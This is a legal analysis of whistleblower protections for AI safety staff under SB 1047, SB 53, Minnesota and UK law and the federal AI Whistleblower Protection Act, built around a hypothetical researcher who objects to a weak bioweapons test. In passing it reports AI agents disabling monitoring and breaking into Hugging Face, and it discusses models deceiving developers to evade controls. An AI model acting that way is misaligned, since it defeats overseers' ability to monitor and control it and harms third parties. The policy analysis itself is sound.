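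The researcher complains that her company's testers withheld tools from the model and made only ten attempts. The bill required the protocol to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of later modifications to a model, and it defined modification to include giving the model tools. If the protocol ignored tools, she could prove the breach by pointing to the omission. The bill set no number of attempts, so her second complaint depended on the protocol. If the protocol required fifty, the company had failed to follow it. If it required ten, she would have to argue that a ten-attempt procedure did not take reasonable care.

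### The whistleblower section

Section 22607 would have barred a developer from retaliating against an employee for giving information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaching the duties above or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The second ground was danger-based protection, and it extended to models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The section also covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

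The researcher knows of a weak test but not of a dangerous model, so the danger ground would have helped her no more than the federal protection in *Chambers*. The breach ground would have filled that gap, because the bill required reasonable care in testing. A careless test would have been a breach even if the model later turned out to be harmless, which is an advantage of a care duty over danger-based protection.

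Her protection could still have depended on who received her report. The bill's ban on retaliation mentioned only disclosures to the two officials, and she wrote to her manager. The bill also required an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the employee, and left section 1102.5 of the Labor Code in place. That section protects internal reports of a breach of state law, including SB 1047 had it been enacted. But if she had warned her manager of a danger without alleging a breach, she might have had no protection under either provision.

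### Arguments over the care duty

In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi defended the duty by arguing that reasonable care is already the default standard in common law, the law that judges develop by deciding cases. A developer would not have had to prove anything or prevent every harm. On this view, the bill would have held AI companies to roughly the same standard as everyone else and spelled out some of what that standard required.

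Courts have long experience with careless driving but none with careless bioweapons evaluations, so the first developers and whistleblowers under SB 1047 would have had to guess what "reasonable care" required. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Zvi's guide worried that a court could stretch "other grave harms" to suit the politics of the day. The reply was an offer to bet that courts would follow the text. That phrase is from the bill's definition of critical harm, but the same worry applies to "reasonable" and "unreasonable".

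Newsom's published objections mostly concerned which models the bill covered. According to The Hill, he wrote that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) reported that his office also said the bill fell short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution". That criticism fits poorly with the bill's duty of reasonable care, which is about as flexible as a legal duty can be.

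The law firm Orrick welcomed the veto. Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) interprets the veto message as a concern about compliance burdens "untethered to specific, articulated risks". The bill named the harms it was meant to prevent, but its duties depended on the size of the model, regardless of how it was used. The bill also let the Attorney General sue developers. OpenAI was among the bill's opponents (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

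A later California State Assembly committee analysis quotes a warning that precautions based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but that if lawmakers wait for better evidence, it may be too late for precautions to help. This warning applies to any safety law written at this stage. A duty of care at least lets the required precautions change as the evidence improves.

Few of these objections concerned the whistleblower section. LawAI found that even people who usually oppose AI regulation objected less to whistleblower protection. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047 later approved of SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted.

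### How negligence law decides what is reasonable

SB 1047 did not define reasonable care, so a court would probably have interpreted the term using negligence law, the part of the common law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

A court first considers whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. This includes dangers that the developer should have discovered, even if it never looked for them. Courts are more reluctant to hold a maker responsible when a stranger deliberately uses its product to commit a crime, even if the maker could have guessed that someone would. SB 1047 addressed such misuse by expressly covering models that "materially enable" a critical harm.

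Industry custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

SB 1047 likewise told courts to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, but made the comparison "not conclusive". There are so few frontier developers that three or four companies could set the custom among themselves. But they would all have had to publish their protocols, so if the researcher's company ran ten attempts and its rivals ran fifty, she could have found that out and put it in her email.

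Learned Hand, the judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, later expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours and could have called for help in time if he had been aboard. Under Hand's formula, care is lacking if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight.

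Jurors rarely see the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula clarifies what two people may be disagreeing about when one of them calls a test careless.

### Two researchers, one test

Suppose the better test, with fifty attempts and the tools that customers will have, would cost $3 million in staff time, computing and delay, and that a biological attack would cause $5 billion of harm. The researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the weak test missed a dangerous ability and, if it did, a 1% chance that somebody uses the ability in an attack. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $5 million. Because this is more than the $3 million cost of the better test, she concludes that the company failed to take reasonable care.

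Her colleague Owen is just as competent. He puts the two chances at 4% and 0.5%, or 1 in 5,000 together. His expected loss is $1 million, so he thinks the company was right not to spend $3 million. The expected loss exceeds $3 million only if the combined chance is above 6 in 10,000, and their estimates fall on either side of that figure.

Arithmetic could settle part of this dispute. If a model succeeds at a task in one of every ten tries on average, and the tries are independent, it will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time and fifty times in a row about 0.5% of the time. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, and any evaluator can check that. Nobody has good data on how often people with a model's help go on to attack anyone, so that part is a matter of judgment.

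The calculation also assumes that the better test would catch all the abilities the first one missed. If it caught only half of them, its benefit on the researcher's own estimates would fall to $2.5 million, less than its cost, so she could be right about the danger but wrong that the company was careless.

On these facts, both beliefs are reasonable, because both rest on defensible estimates and the same formula. A court deciding whether the company had breached its duty would have to choose between them, but a court hearing the researcher's retaliation claim would decide only whether a reasonable evaluator could share her view.

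She needs to show where her numbers came from. The 35% figure would help a lot if it was in her email, but much less if her lawyer worked it out after the company dismissed her. The 1% is easier to attack as speculation. Owen could not win this kind of claim even if he had sent the same email. He believes the test was good enough, so he fails the subjective half of the reasonable belief requirement.

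The size of the harm can matter more than either estimate. If the loss were $50 billion, Owen's 1 in 5,000 would give an expected loss of $10 million, and he would agree that the company should have run the better test. When a precaution is cheap and the possible harm is enormous, people can disagree widely about the probability and still agree on what reasonable care requires. That favors whistleblowers, but the same reasoning can justify the cost of almost any precaution if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. A judge may also distrust a belief that depends on multiplying a huge loss by a guess at a tiny probability.

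### Whether carelessness breaks a "law" in California

Without SB 1047, AI developers still owe whatever duty of care negligence law places on them. If a researcher reports that her company is breaching that duty, it isn't obvious that she is reporting a breach of "law".

Section 1102.5 covers breaches of statutes, rules and regulations but does not mention the common law. But California's basic negligence rule is also in a statute, so the researcher could at least name one. Section 1714 of the California Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". In a 2023 opinion for the state's Court of Appeal, Justice Egerton described this as a rule "born of common law judgments and reaffirmed in statute".

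The difficulty is that section 1714 concerns responsibility for an injury. When the California Supreme Court quoted it in a 1968 case, the plaintiff had already been hurt by a fixture with a concealed crack. Nobody has yet come to harm from the weak test, so the company can say that it hasn't violated anything. SB 1047 avoided this problem because it ordered developers to take care, and a developer that tested carelessly was in breach from that day. (Large fines for the developer generally had to wait for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.)

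A court might also worry that if section 1714 counts, almost any complaint that an employer is careless would become a report of a statutory violation, and the limits of section 1102.5 would mean very little. The question appears to be unsettled, but that consequence would make many judges reluctant to accept her argument.

*Contreras* helps the researcher somewhat because it protected a reasonable misreading of a real statute. She is an expert on evaluations but not on law, and a sensible evaluator could easily read section 1714 as forbidding carelessness. The argument is worth making if she has already lost her job, but it would be a poor reason to feel safe sending the email.

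California judges have created a separate claim for employees whose dismissal violates public policy. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), a divided California Supreme Court allowed the claim to rest on a ban that appeared only in a regulation. CalChamber's *Avoiding Public Policy Violations* describes a preschool director who lost her job because she refused to enroll a child when doing so would have broken the required ratio of teachers to students. A jury awarded her more than $1 million. A researcher who could cite only the general duty to be careful, rather than a specific number like that ratio, would have a much harder time.

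Some other laws and bills put a duty of care on AI developers. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as passed, required reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, but it did not address bioweapons, and the legislature postponed its effective date in 2025. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue developers over harm caused by, among other things, a lack of reasonable care in design. If Congress passed it, the researcher would have a federal statute to cite under section 1102.5, but she would face the same difficulty as with section 1714, because the bill makes developers liable for harm that has already happened.

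### Minnesota and Britain

Minnesota's *Disclosure of Information by Employees* (2025) prohibits employers from punishing an employee for reporting, in good faith, an actual, suspected or planned violation of state or federal "law or common law". The 2012 text did not mention common law or planned violations. The legislature amended the law in 2013, and Littler (2013) noted that the new definition of a report covered common law. The current definition also covers violations by third parties, so an evaluator at an outside testing firm could report the firm's client, an AI developer, with protection.

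In Minnesota, the researcher would not need section 1714. The lack of an injury might still be a problem for her, because a person generally can't sue for negligence until somebody has suffered harm. The company would say that a careless test is not yet a violation of the common law. She would answer that the company has already breached its duty, whether or not anyone can sue, and that it plans to release the model relying on that test. The words "suspected" and "planned" support her, since they would mean little if employees had to wait for the harm to occur. But a court could decide that the legislature meant deliberate violations, since companies don't plan accidents.

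British law is worded more broadly. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and shows one of several listed types of wrongdoing. The UK government's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* lists one of these as "a breach of any legal obligation", a phrase that is not limited to statutes. In *Parkins v Sodexho*, decided around the end of 2001, an appeal tribunal applied it even to an employer's obligations under a worker's own contract. A common-law duty of care should therefore qualify, if the developer owes one to the people at risk.

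The list also includes danger to someone's health or safety, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government’s New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026), and it covers likely wrongdoing as well as wrongdoing that has already happened. A British researcher could therefore plead the same facts as both a breach of duty and a danger, and a tribunal that rejected one ground might accept the other.

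The UK government is now asking whether this list is long enough for AI. It opened a consultation on whistleblowing law on October 12, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes Consultations on Whistleblowing and Employment Status*. It closes on January 8, 2027, and Littler's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) expects the government to respond during 2027. The government mentions risks from frontier models to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure, and asks whether the existing categories are sufficient to capture them, as Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) puts it. Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) reads this as a sign that AI risks might need to be added specifically. The government has not yet proposed any wording.

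The case for a separate category depends on that wording. A category covering only AI risks to public safety would largely repeat the existing health and safety category, although it would reassure employees who doubt that a model's test results fit there. It would add more if it also covered a developer's failure to find out whether a model is dangerous. The researcher is complaining about such a failure, and today she would have to argue that it breaches a duty of care or puts someone in danger.

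Two other questions in the consultation affect the researcher. To be protected when reporting to a regulator, a worker must reasonably believe that her information is "substantially true". Reports to an employer don't have this requirement, and the government asks whether to drop it for regulators too. The researcher could easily meet it for the number of attempts in the log, but less easily for a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack. She would also have to pick the right recipient from a list of more than 90 regulators and other bodies, arranged by sector.

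The government also asks whether the public interest test is clear enough. Some critics call the test vague because the statute doesn't define it. But the National Law Review reports that, according to the consultation paper, parties rarely dispute the test because case law has made it clear. British tribunals have interpreted "in the public interest" since 2013, in disputes from all kinds of workplaces. No court has yet decided how many attempts a careful bioweapons test requires, and cases that would settle the question may be slow to arrive because there are so few frontier developers.

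## Safety frameworks that developers write themselves under California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them. The legislature found that safety would also depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law does not order them to do so. If a developer commits in its framework to fifty attempts at each task in a biological-weapons test, that number becomes a legal requirement for that developer but not for its rivals.

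The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics that the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer decides what to write about each topic. The law covers only "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

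The framework duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify in late January 2026. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, publish basic facts about new models and tell the truth about catastrophic risk.

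### What an employee would point to

SB 53 sets some of a developer's duties directly, while others depend on what the developer has written in its safety framework. The evidence of a breach depends on which kind of duty is involved.

| Duty of a large developer | Who decides what it requires | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with its safety framework | The developer | A passage in the framework, and a log or decision that departs from it |
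| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | The statute | Dated copies of both versions, and the lack of a published justification |
| Publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, summarizing its risk assessments and their results | The statute, but the framework determines the assessments | A release without a report, or an assessment missing from the report |
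| Send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The statute, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | An assessment that the company finished but never summarized for the state |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it manages that risk and follows its framework | The statute | A public statement, and internal results that contradict it |
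| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The statute | A dated record of the incident, and signs that nobody reported it |

The incident deadlines are harder to check than a truck driver's eleven-hour limit because they start only when the company discovers a "critical safety incident". Few events qualify. The term covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and it covers stolen model weights or loss of control of a model if someone is hurt. A weak safety test doesn't count, and neither do most near misses.

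The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and engineers could easily disagree about whether it does. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An employee who thought such an event started the 15-day reporting period would have to argue that the agents had used deception and that the risk had materially increased.

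She also couldn't look up whether her employer had filed a report, because the state keeps these reports out of its public records. But she needs only reasonable cause to believe that nobody filed one. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this gives developers a reason to tell their staff when they file a report.

The ban on misleading statements could help the researcher with the ten-attempt test. If her company's transparency report describes "extensive testing" that found no meaningful help with biological weapons, she can compare that claim with the log. Under Sarbanes-Oxley she would have had to suspect fraud, but SB 53 covers statements that are merely misleading, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. That defense is harder to make because she had already emailed the company about the test's weaknesses. But she sent that email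 before the company had published anything, and SB 53's whistleblower section protects reports that a developer "has violated" the law. She would therefore be wise to complain again once the transparency report is out.

### Who can report

Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties, because SB 53 is a state statute. A second section applies only to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and it also gives them danger-based protection for reports of a catastrophic risk. The researcher probably belongs to this group, although nobody yet knows how broadly courts will define it. Neither section generally covers contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing.

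SB 53 relies heavily on these employees. Its drafters had planned to require independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly committee analysis. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but must first learn that a company has departed from its framework.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

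OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, meaning that it might automate serious cyberattacks. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

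The dispute concerns one entry in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table lists the threshold, risk and safeguards for each dangerous capability. The disputed entry, under the safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", and it applies to large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative, rather than to stop people from misusing it. The entry has no exceptions. But according to the risk column, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

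OpenAI relied on that phrase. It wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The wording could suggest that any model with High cybersecurity capability needed the safeguards before internal deployment. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had it.

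The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not show the model lacked this ability, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The critics have the better reading of the text. The framework uses the word "require" without conditions, and it lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore have made its argument in a safeguards report to its internal Safety Advisory Group. Instead, it used the argument to explain why the requirement didn't apply at all. OpenAI's reading does have some support in the text. The framework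 calls the entries "guidelines" and has staff work out how the risk could arise before they choose safeguards. If the risk arises only with long-range autonomy, a model without it has little need for the safeguards.

It was also uncertain whether the model had that autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The model completed 80% of the scenarios in a set of simulated network attacks, and OpenAI thought its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But it solved none of an outside laboratory's multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI also conceded that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

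Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling appears to have settled whether OpenAI broke the law, so the claim remains an allegation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. If a court accepts that theory, an employee who reports a misleading safety promise may be able to cite the unfair competition law as well as SB 53.

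### An employee with the same complaint

Suppose an engineer at a company with the same framework had made the Midas Project's complaint to her manager, and the company had fired her for it. She would have a legal basis, because SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework and she could quote the relevant entry. Her belief that the company had breached it would probably also count as reasonable. If the company called its own wording ambiguous and conceded that it could give that impression, it practically admitted that a reasonable person could have read it her way.

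The company's best reply is that the engineer knew what it had meant by the sentence. Waldon, the accountant at the funeral company, lost largely because she knew that the SEC staff's bulletin didn't apply to her documents. But that bulletin's scope was clear, whereas an engineer can know how her managers interpret a sentence and still think they are wrong.

She would be much worse off if she had refused to work on the release, because she would have to prove an actual breach, and OpenAI's reading might prevail. The Attorney General would also have to prove a breach before collecting a penalty. An ambiguous framework can therefore leave an employee fairly well protected even though her report leads to no penalty.

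The same framework led to another dispute in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model behind the attack appeared to meet the criteria. An employee who agreed with him would have had to defend her reading of "many" and "hardened", although the attack would have given her strong evidence of what the model could do.

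Developers can write much more specific rules if they choose. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, that xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If SB 53 had been in force, an employee could have reported a breach by citing the two numbers, and xAI would have had to rely on an exception. Google's framework is closer to an open-ended standard. In it, Google promises new evaluations after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A version of Gemini that Google updated in February 2026 scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.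 Google first said that its existing evaluations still applied, then that it had carried out additional ones.

If her employer had adopted OpenAI's wording, another passage in the framework would help the researcher with the ten-attempt test. OpenAI intends its tests to approximate everything a misuser could get out of a model "with the best presently-available scaffolds", meaning the software that lets a model use tools. A test that withholds search and coding tools is hard to reconcile with that. The passage sets no number of attempts, so she would have to argue that ten are too few to approximate a patient misuser. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes a similar gap in the sections on safeguards, which generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

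### When the developer changes its promises

A developer can remove a promise from its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't require the justification to be good. Suppose the researcher's company has promised fifty attempts but runs only ten on March 1. She objects on March 3, and on March 10 the company amends the framework to require only ten. Her report remains sound because the framework required fifty when the company ran the test. She should keep a dated copy of the old version to show this.

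If the company had made the change on February 25, it could have waited until late March to publish it. The framework on its website would have been out of date until then, and she could reasonably have believed it still applied unless somebody had told her otherwise. But if the company runs another ten-attempt test in April, she can no longer call the test a breach of the framework. She would need to point to a misleading statement about the test or evidence of a danger.

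A company's explanation of a promise can also change the promise. If a note like OpenAI's changes what the framework requires, it is arguably a material modification, and the company has to publish a modified framework with a justification. The company has no such duty if the note only explains what the words always meant. An employee who thinks her employer has changed a promise while claiming only to clarify it could report that as a separate breach.

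In the best-known retreat from a safety promise, Anthropic in February 2026 dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher recounts. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. SB 53 bans misleading statements, so employees at a company that did give in to such pressure could report the statements that resulted.

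However, the removed pledge was probably never enforceable under SB 53. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. Gallagher calls this document much thinner and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. So even in January 2026, a researcher who believed Anthropic was about to break its pause pledge would have struggled to name a law requiring the company to keep it.

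She could have argued that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits SB 53's definition of a framework quite well, since the law defines one as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have answered that the law requires a developer to comply with one framework and that it had chosen which. That answer is plausible, but the statute doesn't address a company that publishes two documents fitting the definition. A sensible employee might think both were binding.

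### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the companies voluntarily committed to "robust internal controls" in the document, which was described as a "statement of principles".

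A company doesn't break any law by breaking the accord. If the researcher tells her manager that weak tests violate it, she has no legal basis under section 1102.5, even if the company has plainly ignored its promise. Hitesman, the nurse, was in a similar position when he relied on his employer's handbook.

SB 53 could supply a legal basis indirectly. If her company copied the commitment into its safety framework, SB 53 would require the company to comply with it. If the company publicly claimed to follow the accord's controls on catastrophic risk when it knew it didn't, that claim could itself violate SB 53. "Robust" is so vague that the company could probably defend a general assurance as an honest opinion. It would have more trouble defending a specific claim, such as that a second team checks every test, if no such team existed.

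### Whether protection discourages strong promises

In early 2025, a working group advising California drafted a report on frontier AI. It recommended protecting employees who report lawful but dangerous conduct, but seemed to limit this protection to reports of conduct that violates company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025) strongly advised against the limit in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments they wrote in a personal capacity and the Institute for Law & AI published. They argued that under this limit, a company can reduce its exposure by having weak policies. They wanted protection to depend on how serious and likely the danger is.

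SB 53 partly addresses this objection. A large developer can't avoid exposure by having no policy, since it must publish a framework that covers all ten topics and review it every year. If it weakens the framework, it must publish the change and give a reason. The duties to report incidents and be truthful apply whatever the framework contains, and employees who work on these risks can report a catastrophic danger without citing any policy.

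But the law doesn't set a minimum strength for the framework, so the incentive that worried Bullock and Arnold remains. If Gallagher's description is fair, Anthropic's separate compliance document is what one would expect from their argument. This is only one example, from a critic of the company, and the threat of a $1 million penalty may have influenced Anthropic more than the prospect of whistleblowers. Anthropic also didn't have to give up its more detailed policy to limit its legal exposure. It kept that policy as a voluntary document, and employees could still report breaches of it internally, but without a clear legal basis.

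Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as a dissenting voice, considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements arguably a strength, because AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. If the legislature had required ten attempts in 2025, every developer might have had an excuse to stop at ten. A developer can instead update its framework as its tests improve, and an employee can then hold it to the improved version. This helps the researcher only if her employer has made commitments that it does not want her to check.

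## "Appropriate" responses in the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Much of what an employee can report under SB 53 depends on what her employer has promised. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, doesn't depend on such promises. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability" to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress. A reasonable belief would be enough. An employee who won her retaliation claim would get her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract could make her give up these rights or go to arbitration first.

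The bill's definitions give a whistleblower three grounds for a report. The first is any violation of federal law, including regulations, that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI. This ground can be specific or open-ended depending on the law she cites, which might set a filing deadline or impose a vague duty. The second is any failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, which is an open-ended standard. The third is any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to steal or otherwise acquire a leading AI system. This is also a standard, but it covers only one subject. Engineers may disagree about what counts as a lapse, but "could potentially" sets such a low bar that many of their disagreements wouldn't matter.

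### The few federal duties on developers

Federal law requires little of AI developers in particular, so the federal-law ground is narrower than it looks. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that asks frontier developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A developer that ignores this request or the White House accord breaks no law.

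The federal government sometimes imposes binding duties on AI companies. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, then rescinded the controls by the end of the month. If S. 1792 had been in force, an employee who found that the company was still breaching the controls would have had a clear legal basis for reporting the breach during those few weeks.

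Laws that don't mention AI count as well. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies for possible consumer protection violations. It has demanded marketing materials from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as documents about their recent security incidents and safeguards, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. An employee who reported that her company advertised a safeguard it didn't have might therefore be reporting a violation of federal law. The researcher with the ten-attempt test could use this argument only if the company had made a misleading claim about the test.

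The federal-law ground would expand automatically if Congress imposed new safety duties. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act would require companies that train frontier models to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. If that act passed, S. 1792 as written would protect an employee who disclosed that a company had failed to report an incident.

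### A danger and a bad response

Federal employees have been able to report a "substantial and specific danger" for decades. S. 1792 uses the same phrase, but its definition of an AI violation also depends on the employer's response to the danger. Under that wording, an employee who reveals only a danger has not revealed an AI violation.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call this a double burden that no comparable statute imposes. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), which support the bill but want Congress to amend it. They slightly overstate the burden when they write that the whistleblower must establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, because the bill protects a reasonable belief in each, but she still has to defend two beliefs. If a judge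 had a 70% chance of accepting her belief about the danger and, having accepted it, a 70% chance of accepting her belief about the response, she would succeed only about half the time.

The bill doesn't define "appropriately", and Gitau and colleagues expect courts to take years to settle what it means. They also fear that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. Most companies will have something to point to, such as a repair request that an engineer marked as finished, the minutes of a meeting or a consultant's memo. A cosmetic response is a good example of an inappropriate one, so this isn't a complete defense, but it gives the company something to dispute in nearly every case. A plan to fix its software helped Stewart Enterprises, the funeral company, in much the same way.

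The wording is least protective of the first person to report a danger. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model gives effective help with a bioweapon. She tells her manager the same day, and the company dismisses her the next day. When she made her report, nobody had had a chance to respond, so she had disclosed a danger but no failure to respond to it. She could point to something the company had already done, such as scheduling the release before the tests were finished. She could also cite *Sylvester*, in which the Labor Department's Review Board protected reports of violations that an employee reasonably thought likely to happen. But a judge who reads the bill literally could hold that her report came too early to be protected.

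In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that the defining feature of S. 1792 is protection for people who disclose a substantial and specific danger. They imagine an employee who warned the government beforehand that an OpenAI model could break out of a cybersecurity test and reach Hugging Face's systems. She would be better off under the bill than under current law, but she would still need to show that she reasonably believed OpenAI was failing to deal with the risk.

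### Deleting the response wording

AIWI and CARMA propose deleting the wording about appropriate responses, so that information about a substantial and specific danger would be enough for protection. Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in the wording, though they think the drafters may have added it innocently.

Simply deleting the reference to a response would create a smaller drafting problem. The bill protects information about "any conduct" that the employee reasonably believes to be an AI violation, and a danger, unlike a failure to respond to one, isn't conduct. If a danger alone could be an AI violation, an employer could argue that the reasonable belief test didn't apply to it and that the employee had to prove the danger was real. The drafters may have mentioned the response to make a violation something that an employer does. Congress could avoid the problem by copying the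 statute for federal employees, which protects information that an employee reasonably believes "evidences" a danger.

The response wording also has a stronger defense than Gitau and colleagues allow, but its benefit to honest employers looks small compared with the risk to someone who gives a first warning. Evaluators at frontier developers look for dangers as part of their job. If information about a danger were enough, every alarming result in a bioweapons test could be a protected disclosure. An evaluator later dismissed for poor work could claim that her results had contributed to the decision, and the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The response wording avoids this by protecting only employees who think the company is handling a danger badly. Even without that limit, though, the evaluator would have to link the dismissal to her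 results before the company had to prove anything, and a company has little reason to punish evaluators for finding the dangers they were hired to find.

The better argument for keeping the wording is that it could help the researcher with the ten-attempt test. Her difficulty under *Chambers*, the Park Police case, was that a weak test isn't a danger in itself. S. 1792 refers to dangers that AI "may pose", so she could argue that ten attempts without tools are a poor response to the possibility that a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The company would still say that this possibility is too speculative to be specific. If Congress deleted the response wording, she would have to present a complaint about a precaution as a report of a danger, which is even harder.

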